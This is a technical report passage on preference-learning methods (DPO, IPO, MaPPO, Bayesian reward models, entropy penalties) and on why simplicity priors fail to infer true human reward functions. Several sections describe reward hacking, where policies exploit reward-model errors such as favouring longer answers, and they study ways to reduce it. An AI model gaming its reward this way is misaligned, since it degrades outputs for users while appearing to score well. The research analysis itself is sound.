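Language-model training usually includes an explicit penalty, but it acts on the policy, not the reward function. RLHF fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and adds the KL penalty only when reinforcement learning starts. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) merges these two steps, which makes it harder to see whether it involves a prior. Two papers from 2025 give different answers.

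### From the KL penalty to DPO

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

Σ π(y)·(r(y) − λ·log[π(y)/π₀(y)]), with the sum running over all responses y.

We have already met the policy that maximises it, π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, and the rearranged form, r(y) = λ·log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ·log Z. Putting the rearranged form into the objective shows why π* is the best policy, because the objective becomes

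λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*).

This is highest when π equals π*, where the KL divergence is zero.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the rearrangement to the policy in training. Any policy π is optimal for the reward function λ·log[π(y)/π₀(y)], plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model ignores that constant. Write w for the winner of a comparison and l for the loser, and let

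h = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)].

The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is then σ(λh), and DPO minimises

loss(π) = −Σ log σ(λh), with the sum running over the comparisons.

This is the reward-model loss from the first section, with a log-ratio of policies in place of the reward. Training needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The loss is lowest when λh = ln 3, so with λ = 1 the trained policy gives A three times the probability of B. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The estimated reward gap is ln 3 in both cases, because λ only affects how much the gap changes the policy.

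### Maximum likelihood or MAP?

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, describe DPO as maximum likelihood. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, describe it as a MAP estimate. In their account, the prior is a distribution over policies,

p(π) ∝ exp(−λ·KL(π ‖ π₀)),

and minimising the negative log posterior gives the DPO loss.

The DPO loss supports the first reading. The negative log posterior under this prior is the DPO loss plus λ·KL(π ‖ π₀), but standard DPO doesn't include the KL term. It uses the reference policy only to convert a policy into a reward function. Each policy corresponds to one reward function, apart from the constants, so the invariance of maximum likelihood applies. If the network can represent any policy, DPO finds the policy that is optimal for the maximum-likelihood reward function.

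Ye and colleagues add a KL term to the loss for training a strong language model on the successes and failures of a weaker one. Their reading therefore fits their own method better than it fits DPO. The match still isn't exact, because they average the first term over the comparisons but don't divide the KL term by the number of comparisons. For N comparisons, this amounts to a prior of exp(−λN·KL), which gets stronger as the dataset grows.

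A small example shows the difference between the two readings. Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, λ is 1, and A wins all four comparisons. DPO raises the probability of A ever closer to 1. With the prior on policies, the posterior density for the probability of A peaks at 98%. This prior is quite weak, since its density at a probability of 1 is half its density at 1/2. As in the earlier examples, the peak depends on the scale. On the reward scale, the same posterior peaks at a reward gap that gives A a probability of only 80%.

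### When all labelers agree

When every labeler prefers the same response, the estimated reward gap is infinite, and the KL penalty cannot offset it, however large λ is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) reports that Azar and colleagues identified this problem in DPO. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so nearly every pair in them is unanimous.

Azar and colleagues proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

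loss(π) = Σ (h − 1/(2λ))².

For a unanimous pair, IPO's loss is lowest at h = 1/(2λ) and rises if h goes any higher. If labelers choose A over B with frequency q, minimising the average loss for the pair gives h = (2q − 1)/(2λ). The corresponding reward gap, λh, is q − 1/2, so IPO uses the choice frequency itself, whereas DPO uses its log-odds.

The next table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the policy's odds of A over B.

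| Labelers who choose A | DPO, λ = 1 | IPO, λ = 1 | DPO, λ = 0.1 | IPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 1.28 | 59,000 | 12 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.57 | 6 trillion | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.65 | infinite | 148 |

With IPO, going from 99% to 100% agreement makes little difference, and λ keeps its effect. But IPO no longer fits the Bradley–Terry model, even when that model is right. Rho says IPO amplifies the signal from close pairs, since its target reward gap is 1/2 for every pair. That is true for a pair with a single label. With many labels, conflicting ones cancel out, so a true gap of 0.2 is estimated as only 0.05.

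Expanding the square in IPO's loss gives h² − h/λ for each comparison, plus a constant. The −h/λ term rewards a larger gap h, and the h² term is a squared penalty like that of a Gaussian prior. A prior's influence on a well-measured gap fades as comparisons accumulate, because the prior enters the posterior only once. IPO's penalty keeps its influence because it is added again with each comparison.

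Rho proposes weighting the comparisons instead. The method, MADPO, first trains an ordinary reward model, then gives pairs with a small estimated reward gap more weight in the DPO loss and pairs with a large gap less. On a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, it beat the next-best method by about 5% at standard sampling settings. A positive weight changes how much a unanimous pair influences the network compared with other pairs, but it can't give that pair a finite optimum.

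### MaPPO

DPO has another weakness because its loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. If training lowers the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser by the same amount, the loss stays the same. The lost probability goes to responses that labelers never compared, whose probabilities don't affect the likelihood.

Lan and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both responses reach the correct answer, 12 minutes, and a separate reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. The paper gives these log-probabilities:

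| Model | Preferred response | Rejected response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

DPO widened the difference between the preferred and rejected responses as intended, but it also made the preferred response far less probable than before. Maximum a posteriori preference optimisation (MaPPO) is meant to prevent this by adding prior knowledge about how much better the preferred response is.

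That knowledge is a number Δ between 0 and 1, the gap between the scores that another reward model gives to the winner and the loser. In the printer example, Δ is 0.04. With r_w and r_l for the rewards that training is estimating, MaPPO multiplies the Bradley–Terry likelihood by

[exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)] / [exp(r_w) + exp(Δ·r_l)].

The likelihood is exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)], so its denominator cancels the numerator of the new factor. The product is exp(r_w) / [exp(r_w) + exp(Δ·r_l)], and the loss for one comparison becomes

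−log σ(r_w − Δ·r_l).

The last step replaces each reward with its log-ratio, as in DPO. When Δ is 1, the result is the ordinary DPO loss. When Δ is 0, the losing response drops out of the loss, and training only makes the winning response more probable.

We can see what happens in between by rewriting the expression inside σ:

r_w − Δ·r_l = Δ·(r_w − r_l) + (1 − Δ)·r_w.

The first part is the usual reward gap, and the second is the preferred response's log-ratio. For the printer question, 96% of the weight is on that log-ratio, so MaPPO works almost like ordinary training on the preferred response, which is why that response keeps its probability. MaPPO did much less to stop the model from separating two equally correct answers, since the difference between them grew to 310.7, nearly as much as with DPO. The probability of the rejected response presumably fell because of what the model learned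 from other pairs.

MaPPO also protected the winning response in a larger test on held-out pairs. Among pairs with a Δ of at most 0.1, DPO lowered the probability of both responses 75.9% of the time, compared with 22.6% for MaPPO. Among pairs with a Δ above 0.5, both methods rarely did this.

MaPPO also improved benchmark scores. Lan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with reference answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate was 15.35% before preference training, 18.24% with DPO and 30.56% with MaPPO. On the 500 technical questions of Arena-Hard, the corresponding figures were 13.1%, 14.2% and 18.4%. Across seven models from three families, MaPPO's lead over DPO ranged from 0.6 to 12.3 points on AlpacaEval and from 3.7 to 13.7 on Arena-Hard.

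MaPPO's advantage over DPO is smaller in direct comparisons. When GPT-4.1 chose between answers from the two methods' models, MaPPO won 52.7% to 53.7% of the time across four sizes of Qwen2.5, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points. Human raters preferred MaPPO for 59.4% of 1,000 prompts, but this test covered only one model.

### Is the added factor a prior?

A prior over reward functions must be fixed before the comparisons, but the MaPPO factor depends on which response won. Suppose a reward function gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, and Δ is 0.5. The factor is 0.93 if the labeler chooses A and 1.53 if the labeler chooses B. A prior would give this reward function the same density in both cases. Lan and colleagues intended the factor to stay between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 whenever the losing response's reward is positive and Δ is below 1.

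The factor can't be a density over rewards either, because its integral over them is infinite. It also grows with the loser's reward. With Δ = 0.5 and a reward of 0 for the winner, the factor is 147 times as large when the loser's reward is 10 as when it is 0, which would be a very strange belief to hold before seeing any comparisons. The factor doesn't solve the problem of unanimous pairs, since the new loss still falls without limit as the winner's reward rises.

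Lan and colleagues' derivation also omits a term. In DPO, λ·log Z cancels because it is the same for both responses. MaPPO multiplies the loser's reward by Δ, so (1 − Δ)·λ·log Z should remain unless Δ is 1. Choosing each prompt's constant so that log Z is zero could justify the omission, but ordinary comparisons don't require that choice.

MaPPO is better described as a penalty that breaks ties between policies that fit the comparisons equally well. The comparisons don't determine the two responses' total probability, and the penalty favours policies that keep the preferred response probable. This may have benefits beyond the preference benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered accuracy on a school mathematics test from 81.7% to 71.3%, while MaPPO lowered it only to 80.1%.

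Δ also carries information that DPO lacks. In iterative MaPPO, the same reward model ranks the responses and supplies Δ, so Δ measures how strongly that model's scores favor the winner. This is extra data about the comparison, not prior knowledge. To test whether the extra data explain the gains, Lan and colleagues compared MaPPO with RPO, which uses the score gap as a target for the policy's own reward gap. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 45.5%, RPO 46.2% and MaPPO 59.2% with the same 7-billion-parameter model. How a method uses the scores therefore matters a great deal. Their accuracy may matter less, because MaPPO still improved iterative DPO from 43.5% to 48.4% with scores from a weak reward model.

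### A sparse prior for reward models

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, put a prior on the reward model itself. *Reward hacking* means that a policy earns a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors, for instance by writing longer answers that are no better. Their model, BNRM, computes the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ θ_k(x, y)·Φ_k, with the sum running over 1,024 factors.

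θ_k measures how strongly factor k is present in a response, and Φ_k is the weight of that factor for all responses. Neither can be negative. In their algorithm, every θ_k and Φ_k has an independent Gamma prior with both parameters equal to 1, so its density is exp(−z) for z ≥ 0. Small values are the most probable, and the negative log of this density is z, the same as the absolute-value penalty in the accuracy-and-length example.

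Duan and colleagues fit the model by variational inference, as in the previous section, and a coefficient η sets the weight of the prior. The best results came with η = 10⁻⁵. This is close to the weight that Bayes' rule would give the prior on the shared weights Φ. The loss is an average over comparisons, so with 40,000 comparisons that weight would be 1/40,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. The prior on θ applies separately to each response and should have a weight of 1, so η makes it about 100,000 times too weak.

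This prior doesn't encode the assumption that length is unimportant. When every preferred response is both more accurate and longer, the same weights tie under this prior as under the absolute-value penalty. BNRM can learn to ignore length only from pairs in which the better response isn't the longer one, or because its network and training procedure favour some solutions over others.

Duan and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons and tested them on held-out comparisons from the same source and on two other sets. They also tried several older remedies. *Label smoothing* treats each label as slightly uncertain. If it gives the loser a share ε of every win, the estimated reward gap can't exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), so smoothing works like adding fictitious losses that increase with the amount of data. The margin method requires winners to lead by a set amount, and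 an ensemble combines several reward models. GRM also trains the network to keep generating text, and InfoRM limits how much information about a response can reach the reward.

| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | HHH Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Margin | 69.6% | 69.8% | 66.1% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
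| GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 66.8% |
| InfoRM | 71.6% | 83.9% | 71.2% |
| BNRM | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

Label smoothing keeps reward gaps finite, but here it didn't improve accuracy on any of the three tests. The larger gains came from methods that change what the network learns to use. This fits the earlier point that a finite estimate can still be wrong.

BNRM's advantage was greatest when data were scarce or unreliable. On RewardBench, a BNRM model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000. With 400,000 comparisons, its lead narrowed from 8 points to 5. When Duan and colleagues applied the method to a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%, and some of that gain may have come from the additional training.

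It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the Gamma prior. When η was reduced to 10⁻⁶, which cut the prior's influence to a tenth, BNRM still scored 72.7% on RewardBench, practically the same as before, although Duan and colleagues describe this setting as the weakest overall. The restriction to non-negative factors, the random noise in training and the network's activation functions could all be responsible. One of those functions sets negative inputs to zero, which produces sparse factors even without a prior.

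The factors are also less reproducible than Duan and colleagues suggest. They had GPT-5 describe the most important factors in five settings with different random seeds, models or data, and they report that seven themes, such as safety refusals, recur throughout. In their results, only four of the seven appear in all five settings. The comparisons and the prior together still allow different decompositions of the reward.

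### Did it reduce reward hacking?

Duan and colleagues tested length bias on pairs in which the rejected response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 for the ordinary model to 0.123 for BNRM. But accuracy rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so BNRM still chose the wrong response nearly two-thirds of the time. A reward model can depend less on length and still prefer attractive formatting or other superficial features.

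In another test, the reward model picked the best of many responses, and a separate "gold" reward model's scores were used as the measure of true quality. Duan and colleagues report that stronger selection led to reward hacking with the ordinary model, while BNRM's choices stayed in line with the gold scores.

They then used BNRM to train two 8-billion-parameter language models by reinforcement learning. They report that the average score on eight benchmarks rose by 12.15 points for one model and 6.57 for the other. But their starting averages don't match the eight scores they list. The listed scores give gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly two-thirds of the larger gain comes from a single trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Reinforcement learning on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it may instead have changed how the model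 presents its answers. For the other model, four of the five rival methods had a higher average than BNRM.

Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the BNRM-trained model and the original model before reinforcement learning. They preferred the BNRM-trained model 51% of the time, the original model 31% of the time, and neither in the rest. GPT-4.1's judgements were similar. The comparison shows that training with BNRM improved the answers, but it can't show how much reward hacking the prior prevented, because it didn't include a model trained with an ordinary reward model.

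### What the KL penalty can and can't do

The optimal policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy π₀ as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood. But this prior is over responses, so the penalty does not change the reward function. It only limits how far the policy moves from π₀ to increase reward.

In the accuracy-and-length example, suppose labelers care only about accuracy but the reward model has learned the weights (0, 2), so it rewards only length. Compared with the typical answer, one better answer has one more unit of accuracy and one more of length, and one worse answer has one less unit of accuracy and three more of length. The next table gives the change in the policy's odds of each answer relative to the typical one.

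| Reward weights and KL penalty | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), λ = 1 | × 7.4 | × 403 |
| (0, 2), λ = 10 | × 1.2 | × 1.8 |
| (2, 0), λ = 1 | × 7.4 | × 0.14 |

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but it also removes most of the improvement, and the policy still shifts more towards the worse answer. A prior that leads to the weights (2, 0) shifts the policy towards the better answer. But the KL penalty can be used without knowing which feature is misleading, and it works well as long as the reference policy rarely produces responses that the reward model overrates.

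A uniform reference policy gives no such protection. The *entropy* of a policy, H(π), measures how evenly it spreads its probability over responses. If there are M possible responses and π₀ gives each a probability of 1/M, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = log M − H(π).

A reward for entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, because the KL divergence from a uniform policy over M responses is the constant log M minus the entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(y)/λ), so only the reward can favour fluent text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible responses of 50 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. The reward model would have to give these low rewards, although labelers have hardly ever compared any.

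Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term. SimPO's success gave them reason to expect this to work. SimPO is a relative of DPO that has no reference policy, and they show that its core formula follows from the entropy objective just as DPO's follows from the KL-penalised one. In practice, SimPO also divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the preferred response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin.

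They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, and GPT-4o mini compared the results with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three models soon *over-optimised* at every strength of the entropy term, meaning that they exploited the reward model and their summaries got worse. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at the same learning rate.

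Lowering the learning rate helped only some of the models. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model did better than before reinforcement learning, but it did about as well without any entropy term. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was also stable at that rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never did better than before reinforcement learning, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Each configuration had a single run, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model's odd result could be chance.

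Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term in these runs by response length, because a policy can raise its total entropy by writing longer responses. The term was therefore not exactly equivalent to a uniform reference policy. They suggest that SimPO avoids the instability because it has a target margin and learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new responses that the reward model can score incorrectly. The entropy bonus fell during training in their stable runs and rose in the over-optimised runs.

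## Can a preference for simple explanations find the true reward?

The Gaussian, Laplace and Gamma priors in the last two sections favour small weights, so what they prefer depends on the features that the weights multiply. A more general approach is to measure how long it takes to describe a reward function. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a reward function R, written K(R), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A *description-length prior* sets

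P(R) ∝ 2^(−K(R)),

so each extra bit halves the probability. A reward function that needs 20 bits starts out 1,024 times as probable as one that needs 30. This is a formal version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Unlike a uniform prior, it can also cover an endless list of reward functions.

In the accuracy-and-length example, the comparisons fitted any weights that add up to 2. Counting words takes one line of code, while checking whether an answer is accurate would take an enormous program. If the prior counts this code as part of the reward function's complexity, it strongly favours the reward function that depends only on length. If the programming language already has a command for accuracy, "2 × accuracy" and "2 × length" are about equally short. In a language with a single command for accuracy plus length, the shortest reward function gives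 them equal weight.

For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of a reward function differ by at most a constant, which is the length of a description of one language in the other. In ordinary prediction this constant eventually stops mattering, because with enough data the difference in how well the hypotheses fit exceeds it. But when reward functions fit all possible data equally well, more data can't reduce the effect of the choice of language.

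### Behaviour as a planner and a reward

So far, this report has taken the model of how people choose as given, usually the Boltzmann formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens if the observer must infer that model too. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

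To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. Observing the person in more environments therefore can't help, although it did when the demonstrator was known to be rational.

Suppose someone has cake for dessert on Fridays and fruit on every other day. Perhaps they like cake best on Fridays and fruit best otherwise, or perhaps they always prefer fruit but give in to temptation on Fridays. Both explanations predict the same desserts.

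Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. For example, the person with the cake might want only broccoli but have a planner that always produces this weekly pattern.

The result also shows that the likelihood of a reward function already depends on a prior. As Armstrong and Mindermann write it,

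P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), with the sum running over the planners.

This likelihood is undefined without the prior P(p) over planners. Standard maximum likelihood puts all the prior probability on the Boltzmann planner, so it makes a very strong assumption about the chooser even when it makes none about the reward.

A uniform prior over planners would be worse. Two desserts and seven days give 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. If every way of assigning policies to reward functions is equally likely, each reward function leads to each policy with probability 1/128. The likelihood is then the same for all reward functions, so the observer learns nothing about what the person wants by watching them.

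### How much could a wrong guess cost?

Armstrong and Mindermann answer this question with a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. The theorem is about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy. For any policy a robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

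Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose policy π₁ has this regret under reward function R. The robot's policy then has regret of at least M/2 under either R or −R. Its total reward under R lies between π₁'s total and the best possible total, which are M apart, so it is at least M/2 away from one of them. If it is at least M/2 below the best, the robot's regret under R is at least M/2. If it is at least M/2 above π₁'s total, then π₁ beats the robot's policy by the same amount under −R, so the robot's regret under −R is at least M/2.

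When a robot chooses between cake and fruit for a single dessert, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Flipping a coin limits its average regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. The theorem describes the worst case without specifying how likely it is. A prior that made the worst reward functions unlikely would greatly reduce the expected regret, and a preference for simple reward functions is a natural candidate.

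### Three degenerate explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help find the true reward. They start from three explanations that fit any policy π, including the one in the cake and fruit example. In the table, the "usual choice" is whatever π does in that situation.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot that maximised this reward would serve |
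|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces π for any reward function | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the usual choice, 0 for any other | The usual choice |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the usual choice, 0 for any other | Never the usual choice |

All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation of π can be. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces π, and this step takes little code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Turning a program for π into a degenerate pair also takes only a few more lines. Suppose that the shortest program for π has a million bits, that applying a planner to a reward function takes 20 bits, and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair takes 50. Then every compatible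 pair needs at least 999,980 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,050.

A preference for simplicity also doesn't favour a reward function over its opposite. The reverse of a planner p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs. A program that describes a person as minimising a list of discomforts is as short as one that describes them as maximising the same list with the signs changed. A robot that mistook the list of discomforts for the reward function and maximised it would make the person as uncomfortable as possible.

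These results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, in which the steps above (applying a planner, reversing a pair, building a degenerate pair from a policy) take few bits to describe. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function, and every other pair has an extremely long description. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

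### Is the true explanation any longer?

The degenerate pairs are simple, but the true pair could be just as simple or simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any pair that matches human judgements about rationality is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments for this.

A full planner has to include the details of human biases, such as how their strength differs between goods. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and this *anchoring* effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so choosing one planner requires information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Philosophers and scientists have long looked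 for a simple way to read people's goals from their behaviour without finding one.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, which is complex too. If a brain combines something like wants with something like planning, the shortest program for the policy may do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true pair, because they would contain that program plus a few extra lines.

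Two explanations of comparable complexity can still have very different probabilities under a description-length prior. In the example above, the shortest possible pair and a degenerate one differ by at most 70 bits out of a million, but a 70-bit difference makes the shorter one 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, times more probable.

The argument from missing information is better. A planner and a reward function together determine how far each choice falls short of the best one. This shortfall is always zero under the greedy pair and the same at every step under the anti-greedy pair. Under the true pair, it varies from situation to situation. Nobody has found a short program that computes it from the policy, though one may exist.

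The conjecture remains unproven, and a simplicity prior might happen to favour the true pair. But counting on this would mean relying on a margin of perhaps a few dozen bits, and changing the programming language can easily shift program lengths by that much.

The argument, if it works, is a problem for reward inference but not for physics, because people use the two kinds of explanation differently. Physicists also explain events by combining two things, laws and initial conditions, and one could rewrite any such theory in a contrived form with the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a variant that makes identical predictions. No data will change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because either theory gives the right predictions. As *preferences as an instinctive stance* points out, the purpose of inferring preferences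 is to satisfy them, not to predict people better. Two reward functions with opposite signs are equally good for prediction but lead a robot to opposite actions.

### Charging for computation time

A *speed prior* penalises explanations for their running time as well as their length. This seems to count against the greedy pair. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to check every action, and each check runs the whole policy to find out what the person would do. With 100 actions, it runs the policy 100 times.

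Armstrong and Mindermann consider two versions of this penalty. If the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, the hundredfold delay adds fewer than 7 bits. If it is the running time itself, the delay can add many more. But neither version affects the indifferent planner, which runs the policy once and ignores the reward.

The greedy pair also survives if the planner receives the reward function as a program and can read its code. The planner checks whether the program has the form "1 for whatever this policy does, 0 otherwise" and, if so, runs the policy once and copies its output. It makes the same choices as before in much less time.

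Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't work either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward function are each as simple as possible. One could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but a contrived explanation could meet that requirement by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in others.

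All of this concerns program length, but researchers who train neural networks use other penalties. In an introductory note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof doesn't clearly extend to every kind of regularisation. He regards the proof as suggestive evidence that regularisation would also be insufficient.

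### Requiring the planner to be competent

People are often bad at getting what they want, but they usually do better than chance. One commenter on Armstrong's post therefore proposed requiring that the person's policy earn much more than random behaviour would under the inferred reward function. This rules out two of the three degenerate pairs, because no policy beats random behaviour under a zero reward function, and the anti-greedy planner does worse than random. The greedy pair still passes. Its reward is for having the usual dessert, so having that dessert earns the maximum.

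To exclude the greedy pair as well, the commenter suggested that the reward function should be simple, so that it can't just list what the person does. A more exact version of this idea compares the complexity of the reward function with the complexity of doing well at it. Let C measure the length of a program plus a charge for the computation it needs. A policy is goal-directed to degree g with respect to a reward function r if every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

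C(π′) ≥ C(r) + C(beliefs) + g,

where C(beliefs) is the cost of describing what the person believes about the world. Chess is a good example. The rule for who wins is short, but a program that plays well in a reasonable time is much more complex, so g can be large. A reward function that copies the policy is about as complex as the policy itself, so g is close to zero. The definition also works if C counts only the length of programs, but chess is then a poor example, because a short program could play perfectly by searching through every possible game.

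This proposal addresses the problem of the greedy pair, which a preference for the shortest pair alone doesn't. It works best for goals that are hard to reach and that people pursue well. It helps little with the desserts, because "always have fruit" is such an easy policy that wanting fruit can't explain anything complex. It also favours goals that people are good at achieving. A person who earns money to support a family is very good at earning money, and "more money" is a simpler reward function than "a happy family". The commenter noticed this problem too and added that the proposal tends to find simple intermediate goals.

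The assumption that people are competent can be wrong. A reply to the comment describes a hypothetical case in which people's actions, for reasons nobody yet understands, make a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that assumed competence would infer that people want that future.

The commenters also disagreed about how many assumptions of this sort are needed. One observed that he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and argued that a few such tests would rule out many dangerous reward functions at once. Armstrong answered that many bad reward functions simpler than the true one would remain. In his view, someone who keeps adding tests until only the true reward function is left has in effect written it by hand.

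### Learning the biases from data

Another approach is to let a neural network learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early paper on this a promising first try. Its method either starts with a planner close to Boltzmann rationality and adjusts it to fit a demonstrator with systematic biases, or trains the planner on tasks where the reward function is already known.

Both versions avoid the theorem by adding information. If a researcher knows that someone wants fruit on certain Fridays and sees them take cake, the network can learn that this person gives in to temptation and apply that to other choices. But the researcher has to know the true reward function in those cases from some other source. Starting near Boltzmann rationality also acts as a prior, as the starting weights did in the accuracy-and-length example. It favours roughly rational planners and so implicitly excludes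 the anti-greedy planner.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a learned planner could lead to better reward estimates than a wrong assumption about the demonstrator's bias. But to learn the planner by gradient descent, they had to replace exact planning with a neural approximation, which reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it. They could measure the errors because their simulated demonstrators had known reward functions.

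### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's reward function or planner that no observation of the person's behaviour could establish. One example is that people do better than chance. Another is that a particular effect is a bias and not a preference. For instance, paying more for chocolate after thinking of a large number is a mistake, but paying more for better chocolate isn't. In both cases a detail of the situation changes what the person pays, so behaviour alone doesn't show which detail matters to them.

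People routinely make such judgements about one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors beyond a preference for simplicity. Like recognising faces, making these judgements feels easy to people but is not easy to program.

A poker example shows how much the inferred reward depends on these assumptions. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would let her opponent, Bob, win. Bob has been betting as if he had it, but Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. Calling is rational under both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. Her reasoning could reveal which one she has, because she would calculate the odds from the cards if she wanted money but study Bob's behaviour if she loved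 him. To tell the difference, though, the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

The same need arises when a system starts from an explicit prior over reward functions. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot at a restaurant and recommends it to friends. Normally this is good evidence that they like it, but it shows very little if the restaurant belongs to their boss, or to a mobster to whom they owe money. Besides a prior for how plausible it is that someone likes hot pot, the system needs a likelihood that captures what ordering it shows, and specifying that likelihood requires knowledge of people.

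It is unclear how many normative assumptions would be enough. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases teach a system to roughly tell them apart. It can then learn the rest from what psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias say about what people want. Without the labels, the system could only treat those texts as more behaviour to predict, and would have no grounds for taking them literally.

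In the pessimistic case, the three categories are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Anchoring, for example, looks formally much like a taste and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A system might then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes on everything else, and greater intelligence wouldn't fix this. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. Someone who eats cake on Fridays but disapproves of it afterwards has a conflict that their eating alone doesn't show. This comparison could reduce the number of labels needed, but deciding whether the eating or the disapproval is the better guide still requires an assumption.

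### When the model of the chooser is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a planner, usually a Boltzmann planner, and put a prior only on the reward function. If the planner is wrong, no reasonable prior on rewards can correct the error.

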